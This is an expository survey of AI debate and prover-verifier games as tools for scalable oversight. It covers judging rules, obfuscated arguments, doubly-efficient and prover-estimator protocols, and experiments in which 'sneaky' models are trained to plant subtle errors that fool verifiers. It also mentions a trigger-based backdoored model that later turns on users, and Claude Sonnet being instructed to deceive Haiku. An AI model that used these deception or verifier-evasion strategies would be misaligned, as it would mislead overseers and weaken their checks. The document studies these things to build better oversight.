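abramdemski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, doubts that any simple way of judging would keep debaters honest. Suppose a person can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. Debaters are supposed to state a subtotal for each half of the list, as in the prime-counting debate. If the judge simply votes for whichever answer seems more likely to be true, abramdemski argues, this strategy goes unrewarded both early and late in training.

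Early in training, the debaters are bad at catching errors, so an unchallenged subtotal is weak evidence and a debater gains nothing by stating one. Late in training, the debater that answers first is nearly always right, because it had first choice of answers. The judge learns to believe it and to treat the other debater's objections as probable lies. Even an exposed lie may not change the verdict, since it could be a mistake that doesn't affect the answer. Once the first debater wins whether or not it is honest, training no longer rewards honesty.

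A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the second debater makes an objection that is ten times as likely to come up when the first answer is wrong as when it is right. If the judge expects first answers to be right 75 percent of the time, the objection raises the judge's estimate of the chance of an error from 25 to 77 percent, and the first debater loses. If the judge expects them to be right 99 percent of the time, the same objection raises the estimate only from 1 to about 9 percent, and the first debater wins. If the judge always knew the true error rate, dishonest answers would start losing to such objections again once about one answer in eleven was wrong. But in the tasks debate is meant for, the judge has no direct way to know that rate.

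Irving and colleagues had worried that honest debaters would forget how to catch lies. In abramdemski's scenario, they still catch lies, but the judge no longer pays attention. Stricter rules have problems too. If the judge accepts every unrefuted statement, whoever speaks last has an advantage. If the first debater caught in a falsehood loses, the safest strategy is to say nothing that anyone can check. In abramdemski's example dialogue, a debater who states a sum and refuses to break it down beats an opponent who states a different sum and gives subtotals that can be attacked.

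Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original proposal, replied with a more detailed rule. When a debater challenges a claim, the debate moves to that claim and the judge decides only whether it holds. When nobody challenges a claim, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in the time left. A debater that justifies its answer beats one that won't, so the silent debater in abramdemski's dialogue would lose. Christiano admitted that the assumption is false early in training. He said it was "basically the open research question" how much a judge can conclude from a claim surviving a debate of a given length.

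Others tried to stop the judge from knowing whom to trust. Rohin Shah, later a co-author of the DeepMind training study, suggested making the game symmetric and drawing new answers whenever the debaters give the same one. Vanessa Kosoy preferred yes-or-no questions with assigned sides, because the judge then can't know in advance which side is right. abramdemski agreed that this largely solves the problem. But assigning sides again leaves one debater with no honest way to win, which Irving and colleagues had wanted to avoid. Kosoy added that even a symmetric game might not be enough if debaters choose their own answers, because a judge who keeps seeing good answers may get used to giving high scores and stop examining the arguments.

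These concerns apply mainly to people and to judge models that keep learning. A frozen judge like DeepMind's can't become complacent, but it also can't learn that its trust is misplaced.

### Judges who know far less than the debaters

Another objection is that the judge may not know enough to follow the argument. One critic imagines a time traveler trying to convince someone from 1800 that he played an online video game that morning, while an equally well-informed opponent denies it. The judge has never heard of electricity, let alone the internet. The critic argues that debate assumes that claims break down into parts a judge can check in reasonable time, that judges can understand them in principle, and that judges are well-intentioned and impartial. In the critic's view, it also assumes that a true explanation is easier to get across than a simple false one, and that the debaters aren't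 deceptive.

Shah replied that the judge never has to understand the whole argument. The opponent gets one chance to attack and should choose the weakest point, so the judge might only have to decide whether two balloons repel each other after being rubbed on hair, which a person from 1800 could test. The opponent's choice not to attack anything else is evidence that the rest is sound. Shah accepted that the judge needs some minimum level of ability, and that a dog couldn't do it, but he thought people could come to understand any concept given enough time. He also expected bad motives to be manageable, because a company that uses debate to check its own systems wants correct verdicts.

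Shah said that an opponent can answer a simple false explanation by pointing to one of its false consequences. The critic was not fully convinced, and gave the example of a mistake in accepted physics that both debaters know about. One debater argues within the accepted theory and sounds plausible, while the honest one has to teach the judge a new theory before time runs out. Shah agreed that this rewards deception in a short debate. The critic later decided that refuting a lie is easier than it seemed, because the honest debater could start by showing where the accepted theory fails and then introduce the new one gradually. The critic withdrew most of the objections, and both concluded that everything depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

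Shah said debate does not assume honest debaters, because its purpose is to give the opponent a reason to expose dishonest ones. But he did worry about deception that the opponent could not detect in advance. For example, a model might behave well until it encounters the factors of a huge number that nobody has yet factored, and only then turn against its users. In theory, Shah said, developers could solve this by letting each debater inspect the other's internal workings. Irving and colleagues had proposed something similar, and expected it to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute in front of a judge.

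## The case for training a deceptive prover on purpose

Defenders of debate hope that a capable opponent will make lying a losing strategy. Other researchers reward a model for lying and then train the checker on its lies. They argue that a checker trained only on honest mistakes won't recognize errors that a model has optimized to look right. A model trained to win a checker's approval may find such errors anyway, as the answerer in the DeepMind study did. If developers deliberately train a model to produce them, on problems whose answers they know, they can label every error and teach the checker to reject it.

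### Why the verifier should move first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover-verifier game and applied it to yes-or-no questions. A trusted but limited verifier tries to answer correctly after receiving a single message from a more powerful prover. The prover's reward rises as the verifier leans more strongly toward yes, whether or not yes is correct. The prover therefore has an incentive to help when the correct answer is yes and to deceive when it is no.

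Anil and colleagues took two requirements for a good verifier from the theory of interactive proofs. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the right answer is yes. It is sound if no prover can convince it when the right answer is no. A verifier can meet one requirement without the other by always giving the same answer, yes for completeness or no for soundness.

Whether training can produce a verifier with both properties depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover goes first, the verifier then learns its best response, and the right answer is yes half the time. The prover's loss, which it tries to make small, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the verifier assigns to yes. If the messages are informative, the verifier might assign 99 percent to yes when yes is true and 1 percent when it is false. The prover's average loss is then

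½(−ln 0.99) + ½(−ln 0.01) ≈ 2.31.

If the prover's messages carry no information, the verifier assigns 50 percent every time, and the prover's loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. So the prover does better by sending useless messages, even though it could have proved the half of its claims that were true. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much noise that people can't tell what is true.

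The incentive changes if the verifier commits first. It can adopt a rule of accepting only what it can check, and the prover's best response is then to supply a real proof whenever one exists. This is a Stackelberg game, in which the leader chooses a strategy knowing that the follower will respond as well as it can. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier leads, and sees the problem only after choosing its strategy, the players are at an equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound. If the verifier sees the problem first, it can choose the right answer without learning to check anything. If both players choose at once, the good outcome is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

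According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), this result is severely limited in theoretical strength because it assumes a verifier that never accepts a false claim.

Anil and colleagues also trained small neural networks to play the game. In one task, a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contains one plus sign, and the verifier has to name its color. The verifier can look at only part of the grid, so the prover tells it where to look. The prover learned to send the location of the plus when its claim was true, and the location of the most convincing patch when it was false. The verifier learned to inspect the patch and reject the false claims.

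High accuracy during training would not have shown that the verifier was sound, because a verifier can also score well by noticing a "tell", an incidental feature of the prover's messages that gives away its false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it, first by continuing to train the prover and then by directly optimizing messages for acceptance. Nearly everything the verifier accepted was still true, with a precision of 1.0 against the prover and 0.99 against the optimized messages. Under the same attacks, a verifier trained with a prover that only helped accepted every false claim.

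This comparison supports training a deceptive prover quite directly, but it comes from a task where looking in the right place settles the question, and a paragraph of reasoning can't be checked that decisively.

### How OpenAI trained the game on language models

Kirchner and colleagues relaxed both requirements, because neither language models nor people check perfectly. Completeness now means that the helpful prover is usually right and the verifier usually accepts its correct solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rarely accepts wrong solutions from provers of the same kind as the helpful one that have had a limited amount of training to fool it. They proved a version of the verifier-first result for provers that could produce any solution. Real language models can't, and training may not reach the equilibrium, so they treated the theorem as a guide.

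In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), each round starts by training the verifier, to approximate the order that the theory recommends. The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, and the sneaky prover is prompted to include a subtle flaw in its solution. To avoid running short of data, OpenAI added 100,000 synthetic problems from ChatGPT to the grade-school problem set before dividing it between prover and verifier. The verifier's next training set includes the solutions that fooled it, so the sneaky prover has to find a new way to fool it each round.

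The prover's reward, called signed relative convincingness, depends on *V′*, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions that the prover wrote to the same problem in the same role. Let *c* be +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and let *h* be +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Then

*R* = *c* × *h* × *V′* if *V′* is above zero, and *R* = −1 otherwise.

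Suppose the batch averages 0.8 and one solution scores 2.0, which is 1.2 above average. Its reward is:

| Role | Solution is correct | Solution is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Sneaky | −1.2 | +1.2 |

A solution that scores below the average gets −1 in all four cases. A wrong solution from the helpful prover that scores 0.3 above average gets −0.3, so it earns more than a correct one that scores just below average. Only correct solutions can earn the helpful prover a positive reward, but the formula still breaks a condition of the theorem, which requires any solution that fits its role to earn more than any solution that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this because putting convincingness first made training work better in practice.

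### How much harder the verifier became to fool

In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training steps before its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. This could mean the verifier was improving, or it could be a side effect of using one model for both roles, since training for one role can interfere with the other. To separate these explanations, Kirchner and colleagues trained new attackers that played only the sneaky role, using three reward formulas, one of which simply rewarded high verifier scores.

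These attackers also generally needed more training steps to succeed against later verifiers. Larger verifiers resisted the attacks better. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining computation, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computation remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

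Kirchner and colleagues also gave the verifier batches of solutions, half of them correct, and checked whether the one it scored highest was correct. This gets harder as the batch grows, because the verifier fails if it scores even one wrong solution above all the correct ones. Later verifiers also did better on this test. Kirchner and colleagues caution that their attacks are far from complete, and that they know of no simple way to test a verifier against every prover of a given kind.

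The sneaky prover's errors also became less obvious. OpenAI gives the example of a problem about ages: Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover got Shawna's age right but calculated 5 times 9 as 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic was correct, so a reader who checked only that would miss the mistake. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of the wrong solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. So each solution still contained a flaw that GPT-4 could detect, surrounded by increasingly sound reasoning. But the errors weren't always subtle, and one late solution gave November 11 days.

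The method also depended on the size gap between the two models. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining computation. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the provers wrote degenerate text. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work, and that a prover the same size as its verifier can easily predict the verifier's mistakes. They couldn't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both cases.

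### When the liar's style gives it away

A verifier can also learn to identify which prover wrote a solution instead of judging whether it is correct. In the verifier's training data, most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are incorrect. If all the sneaky solutions opened with "First we need to" and all the helpful ones with "We start by", the verifier could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly by their opening words alone. In the next round, the sneaky prover could fool it just by changing its opening. Anil and colleagues had warned about this kind of "tell".

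Kirchner and colleagues measured the problem by training a very small classifier to tell which of the two roles had written a solution, where a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. By the end of the first round, the classifier scored close to 1, probably by using surface features. It stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round, which is a good sign because it means the verifier could no longer rely on style.

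The choice of reward seems to have mattered. Under an alternative formula, the prover received the verifier's score when its solution fit its role and −2 when it didn't, so the sneaky prover could avoid the penalty with any wrong solution. Its accuracy dropped quickly, its solutions became convincing only slowly, and the two roles remained easy to tell apart in every round. The verifier also didn't get steadily harder to fool, since the number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose again only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues hypothesize that once the two styles separate, the verifier learns almost nothing about correctness from further samples. If they are right, a deceptive prover is useful for training only while its solutions look like honest ones.

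### What checkable solutions cost in accuracy

The helpful prover ended up less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, at about 60 percent versus 80 percent according to Kim and Lee. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap the legibility tax, where legibility means how easily a reader can check a solution. OpenAI reports that the game produced half the improvement of training for correctness alone.

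The more accurate model's solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and late in training became mostly unintelligible even when the answers were right. People checking them under time pressure made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from before this training. A developer who has no other way to check a model's answers might accept some loss of accuracy to keep its solutions readable.

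Kirchner and colleagues thought their measurement might exaggerate the tax, because they had trained the model's working and its explanation as one text. They suggested separating the two, and Kim and Lee at KAIST later did so in their decoupled prover-verifier game. Kim and Lee trained a solver for correctness alone, froze it, and then trained a second model, the translator, in two roles. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier, while the sneaky translator had to argue convincingly for a wrong answer.

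The separation creates a new problem. A faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so in the theoretical version of the game it earns reward for making a wrong answer convincing, just as the sneaky translator does. Kim and Lee avoided this in training by giving no translation a positive reward when the solver is wrong.

On 1,024 test problems, the trained solver was right 57.0 percent of the time alone and 56.9 percent with its translator, which kept the solver's answer in 99.8 percent of cases. For comparison, a model trained with an ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3 percent, up from 9.6 percent before training. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved.

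These results show that a translator can preserve accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that its text is easier to check. Kim and Lee ran two rounds with already old, small models (Llama 2 7B as solver and translator, Qwen2 1.5B as verifier). They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but no people checked them. Their ordinary game also did much worse than OpenAI's, which they acknowledge may be partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

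### Using the liar to train critics

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover might be useful as a "tampering model", which plants subtle errors in solutions so that critics can practice finding them. Labeling real mistakes step by step takes a lot of work, because somebody has to find where each solution goes wrong. When a model plants an error on purpose, the developer already knows what the flaw is.

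*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea. Its "sneaky generator" takes one correct step from a model's solution to a math problem and rewrites it to contain an error. To confirm that the new step is wrong, the researchers have the same model finish the problem several times from each version. They keep the pair only if the model succeeds at least 75 percent of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. A critic then judges the altered step. If it catches the error, the critic gets +1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

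This game raised the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-labeled reasoning steps, from 70.8 percent to 76.8 percent after one round and 77.7 percent after two. The generator also improved at first, fooling the original critic 20.6 percent of the time before the game, 32.5 percent after one round and 30.3 percent after two.

Against the critic from the first round, however, the improved generator won only 13.2 percent of the time. When Chen and colleagues trained the next critic on data from those matches, its accuracy dropped from 76.8 to 72.0 percent. They think it may have overfitted, since it had little left to learn from an opponent it usually beat. They reached the final accuracy of 77.7 percent by training on matches between the improved generator and the original, weaker critic. The generator in the failed round was too weak for its critic, while OpenAI's equal-sized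 verifier may have had the opposite problem, a generator that could predict it too well.

In a third design, the model that solves the problems also has to resist the lies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, let a prover solve a math problem and then gave it a critique. If the solution was wrong, a helpful critic pointed out the mistake. If it was right, a misleading critic invented one. The prover didn't know which critic it was facing and had to decide whether to change its answer. The critic was trained on a misleading critique only if that critique made the prover abandon the right answer in more than 75 percent of repeated attempts.

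The prover's gains were small. On 500 competition-style problems, the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from 49.4 percent to 49.0 after one round and 51.7 after two. A smaller Qwen model rose from 55.4 to 57.6, then fell to 56.1. Wang and colleagues credit Llama's improvement in the second round mainly to stronger attacks from the misleading critic. This explanation is plausible, but they based it on reading sample games and didn't test it separately.

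*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same design, pairing a generator that corrupts correct reasoning steps with a model that scores each step. The generator again learns to make subtler errors as the scoring model gets better at detecting them.

### Whether the checker needs a trained liar

Two simpler alternatives would avoid rewarding a model for being wrong. The first is to reward the prover for the verifier's approval without assigning it a role, then retrain the verifier on the resulting mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues tried this as a baseline that resembles ordinary RLHF. In each round, they rewarded the prover only for a high verifier score until the prover's accuracy fell below 20 percent, then added its right and wrong solutions to the verifier's training data.

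The verifier usually became harder to exploit in this version too, especially when it had between 0.3 and 1 percent of the prover's computation. Its resistance to the attackers from the main experiment improved in only some rounds. So a verifier can learn from deception that the prover wasn't told to produce, though less reliably. This version also doesn't reward the prover for being correct, and Kirchner and colleagues found no evidence that its solutions became easier for people to judge.

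The second alternative is to ask a model to lie. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to graduate-level science questions and told it to defend a wrong answer to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku, which had no warning of the deception, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1 percent). When the instructions also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs (9.1 percent).

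Those rates are low for a verifier with no training against liars, but they don't show that deliberate adversarial training is unnecessary, because the prover got no reward for succeeding and no practice at finding what Haiku tends to miss. OpenAI's sneaky provers had thousands of training steps to search for such weaknesses. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cautions that the rates describe two particular strategies and don't limit what a better deceiver could achieve.

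### The need for known answers

Without ground-truth labels, researchers running OpenAI's game can't tell whether a sneaky prover has fooled the verifier or accidentally got the problem right. Wang and colleagues need labels to decide which critic the prover meets. Chen and colleagues don't need labels on individual steps during the game, but they do need to know whether each completed solution is right, and they prepared both players with a human-labeled data set.

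Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where known answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They hope that a model trained to write checkable solutions to problems with known answers in many fields would keep doing so on problems without them. They also propose replacing some known answers with indirect signals, such as whether a model's answers agree with one another. They tested neither idea, and their experiments used only grade-school math.

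## Obfuscated arguments, where lying can cost less than refuting

An honest debater can refute a false argument only if it can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people in their debates could often build a false argument whose flaw neither side could locate. They had no fix, and the problem became the main theoretical challenge to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

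### Debates between people about physics

Barnes, Christiano and their team ran debates with human debaters and human judges on physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One side defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Some of the online workers they used as judges were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team then kept only judges who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but would still find the problems hard.

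The dishonest debaters had simpler tricks available, and the team changed the rules to stop them:

| Trick | Rule that counters it |
|---|---|
| Answering vaguely and steering away from weak points | Debaters state explicit claims and objections, the debate continues on just one of them, and whoever wins the last round wins |
| Making true claims that together suggest something false | Each round also asks which answer the claims favor, and the debate can continue on that question |
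| Using an ambiguous phrase and choosing its meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement, that doesn't know how the debate went on |
| Asking the same question over and over so the debate never ends | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next |
| Overstating how certain a claim is | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |

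Nobody can save a copy of a person, so one substitute was a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate. The scoring rule discourages a debater from giving a claim a 99.99 percent probability when the honest figure is 98 percent. The exaggeration looks better 98 times out of 100, so counting wins would reward it. Under a logarithmic score, compared with the honest figure, it gains about 0.02 each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over 100 debates, that is a gain of about 2 and a loss of about 10.6.

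None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of those statements in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support its conclusion easily, without needing to know which of its claims are false.

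Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic, where an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Suppose the debater wants to defend a false claim F. It picks some A that has an even chance of being true and asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on A. It then defends each with two more statements, using new facts B and C that neither side can settle:

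| Statement | False only when |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If "if B, then A", then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is true |
| If "if C, then 'if A, then F'", then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is false |

Whatever the facts are, one of the four statements is false and three are true. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, and still only one is false. The liar has to write out only the branch under dispute, and doesn't need to know anything beyond a supply of unsettled facts. To find the false statement, the opponent would have to settle seven of those facts in a row.

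The physics arguments were less tidy but had the same property. At every early branching point, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and the only apparent way to find it was to check every claim. Barnes and Christiano published sample arguments without win rates. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, one of the researchers replied that they hadn't tested this systematically. So the experiments show that skilled people can build such arguments and that the team's own debaters couldn't refute them, but they don't show how often other experts could.

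### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose a dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion in 100 plausible steps, one of them wrong. Neither debater knows which step is wrong, because each is a hard question in itself. The opponent knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but may challenge only one step. The judge settles that step, and whoever was right about it wins. The opponent has to guess which step to challenge, so the dishonest debater wins 99 debates out of 100.

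The opponent could say instead that some step must be wrong, although it can't tell which. This is true, but a dishonest critic of a sound 100-step argument can say the same thing. In both cases, the judge sees one debater defend a long argument and the other say that it probably contains a mistake somewhere. Checking a few steps hardly helps. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one wrong step. If one randomly chosen step is correct, the chance of a flaw falls from 50 to 49.7 percent. After ten correct steps it is still 47 percent, and after fifty it is 33 percent.

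A judge who accepts every argument that survives one challenge will accept the false one 99 times out of 100. Rejecting long arguments whenever the opponent expresses a general doubt will also reject the true ones and reward critics for expressing doubt.

Honest debaters can't avoid this by keeping their arguments short. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out, the debaters had made 20 or 30 claims well before the end. In one of them, the largest disagreement over a claim at the bottom was between about 100 percent and 96 percent confidence, and judges often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to ask. An expert may know the answer through concepts and instincts built up over many problems, but in a debate has to replace them with a long chain of steps that a layperson can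 check.

One reader proposed that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The reply was that the honest debater's reasons may be hard to defend. For example, a physicist may feel from experience that one approach to a problem will get messy and another won't, but a judge cannot check this feeling.

### Why narrowing the dispute doesn't help

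Debate was supposed to handle long arguments by recursion, the repeated narrowing used in the prime-counting debate. That worked because Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was false. If he doesn't know, each narrowing is another guess. If the flawed step itself breaks down into 100 steps, one of them wrong, his chance of finding the flaw falls to 1 in 10,000. Repeatedly halving the original 100 steps doesn't help either, because he would have to guess which half contains the flaw correctly about seven times in a row.

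Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The honest debater presents the test and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that both ranges look equally likely to contain one. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but identifying which one would be a step toward factoring the number, and finding a factor this way would take about a thousand correct guesses in a row. The dishonest debater likewise says that a step in the honest proof must be wrong, but that it can't tell which.

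They don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that proofs about the test are much easier to check than claims about factors, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence for the argument about the test but not for the one about factors. Their physics arguments were more worrying because they had no such obvious difference between the honest and dishonest ones.

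Repeating the debate works only if the number of steps is small. If each debate has a 1-in-100 chance of catching the flaw, the opponent needs 69 debates for an even chance of catching it, and if the chance is 1 in 10,000, it needs about 6,900. Barnes and Christiano note that a developer able to check that many steps could have both debaters write out their whole arguments and run a model over them to look for errors.

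This greatly reduces what debate can reliably settle. In the original analogy with complexity theory, debate could settle any problem in PSPACE, and Barnes and Christiano had extended this to a larger class by allowing debaters to question copies of each other. Both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. For debaters with realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano now expected to trust only conclusions in the class MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out in full and check.

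### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, developed a protocol for this smaller class. Alice writes out every step of her argument. Bob reads all of it and points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computation than working through the argument takes, and that the judge's effort doesn't grow with the argument's length.

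In the 100-step case, Bob now checks every step and finds the wrong one, as long as each step is small enough for him to predict how a person would judge it. In the basic version, the honest side always wins, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The claim that lying is harder than refuting therefore holds again for every argument that meets the assumptions.

Doubly-efficient debate suits tasks like drafting a legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so somebody has to check every passage, but experts don't have time to read a whole contract for each training example. In the debate, the expert reads only the passage that Bob disputes.

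People sometimes disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyzed a version with uncertain verdicts. Suppose Alice is reviewing the literature on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, the developer asks human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

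The guarantee is weaker here. The honest side wins at least three times in five, so a developer has to repeat the debate to be confident in the result. The guarantee also requires that the conclusion not change much if every judgment in the argument shifts slightly. Let K be the largest ratio of the change in the conclusion's probability to the shift in individual judgments. The number of human ratings grows with the square of K, so it stays constant for longer arguments only if K does. That constant number can still be large, since the published protocol requires millions of ratings of the disputed step even when K is 1. Constants like these usually reflect what is convenient in a proof, and a working system might need far fewer ratings.

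The larger drawback is that Alice must write everything out. If each of her 100 steps needs 100 smaller steps before a person could judge it, she has to write 10,000 steps and Bob has to check them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their later work that a programmer would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up the main benefit of recursion, which was examining only a small part of an argument too big to write down. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and it doesn't cover judges who are consistently wrong about some questions.

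### Putting odds on every step

Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 design, brings back recursion. Bob assigns a probability to each part of Alice's claim, and Alice has to find the error in his probabilities, so Bob no longer has to know where the flaw in her argument is.

Suppose Alice presents the false 100-step argument and Bob, who can't locate the flaw, gives each step a 99 percent chance of being true. Alice picks a step and says his figure is too low. The judge will probably find the step true, but Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, which is only one percentage point. If she hides the flaw again one level down, his error is about a hundredth of a point. She can't do better without knowing where the flaw is, and if she knew, her argument would no longer be obfuscated.

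But Bob can answer a true 100-step argument the same way. He gives each step 99 percent and says he expects exactly one to be wrong, though he doesn't know which, so the conclusion is false. He is off by 100 percentage points on the conclusion but by only one on each step, so the honest Alice can only expose a one-point error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only when her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about its parts can't add up to a large error about its conclusion. Suppose she claims that most of 600 studies support a drug, and she counts 400 that do. Her claim fails only if at least 100 of those 400, or one in four, are wrong. If Bob lowers the probability that each of the 400 is right by one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion falls by at most four points. Her argument has a stability of 4, where lower is better,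 while the 100-step argument has a stability of 100.

Rearranging the 100 steps doesn't help. If Alice combines them in pairs, each pair has a stability of only 2, but she needs seven levels of pairing, and the factors multiply to 128.

The formal guarantee depends on the argument's stability, ρ, and the number of levels of recursion, *d*. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does. If she lies, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by being right, but the incentive is small. With a stability of 4 and three levels, the amount at stake is 1/256.

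The amount of computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of parts at each step, because he has to consider the possible combinations of true and false parts. A step with 100 parts has about 10^30 combinations, so the protocol is practical only when Alice divides each claim into a few parts.

The guarantee against a lying Alice holds even if her argument is unstable, because she loses on average with an unstable argument whether or not her conclusion is true. This errs on the side of safety, but it also prevents the protocol from rewarding some correct answers, such as those that depend on mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future system might check mathematical claims by computer and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

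Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good Bob exists, but they do not give a practical way to find him. Their proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, and they point out that nobody can run this procedure because obtaining those answers would take exponential computing power. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent that has adapted to her. They leave testing this with language models to future experiments.

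### Losing for a fragile argument

In 2026, Li and colleagues covered the same class of problems with the simpler rules described earlier. Bob either objects that Alice's argument is too fragile or picks one of its parts at random, with more important parts more likely to be picked. To do this, he only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the parts.

Their measure of sensitivity turns out to be the same number as ρ, and at each level Bob has at least a 1-in-ρ chance of picking a false part:

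| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Chance of ending on a false part after three such levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 of 600 studies agree | 240 of the 540 | 2.25 | at least 1 in 11 |
| 400 of 600 studies agree | 100 of the 400 | 4 | at least 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | 1 of the 50 | 50 | at least 1 in 125,000 |
| All of 100 steps hold | 1 of the 100 | 100 | at least 1 in 1,000,000 |

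The protocol needs a limit on sensitivity. If the limit is 4, Alice loses at once with the 100-step argument, even when every step is true. If the limit is 100, she may present the argument, but a single debate catches a lie only 1 time in 100. Running the debate 100 times would catch her with 63 percent probability, and running it 300 times with 95 percent.

Li and colleagues then proved that no other protocol of this kind can do much better. For any checker that has an honest Bob, sees the argument's full structure, and can ask for human judgments on any steps it likes, there is some way to place the flaw so that *m* judgments change its chance of accepting the 100-step argument by at most *m* percentage points. Ten judgments can therefore make the checker at most ten percentage points more likely to accept a true argument than a false one. To be right 90 percent of the time in both cases,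 it needs at least 80 judgments.

This lower bound assumes that human judgment is a black box, so the debaters and the judge can ask what a person would say about a step but can't use knowledge of how people reach their answers. Researchers in classical complexity theory got past similar limits by using the internal structure of the computation they were checking. Li and colleagues consider this implausible for people, since it would be like reading the code that implements human judgment. They suggest that Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice might help in some other way, but they don't have a protocol that uses it.

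Removing the opponent may not avoid the difficulty. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents protocols in which a single prover convinces the judge. According to Li and colleagues, these work only if either the result survives errors in a small fraction of the judgments, which is a special case of low sensitivity, or the judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern, which there is no evident reason to expect of human judgments.

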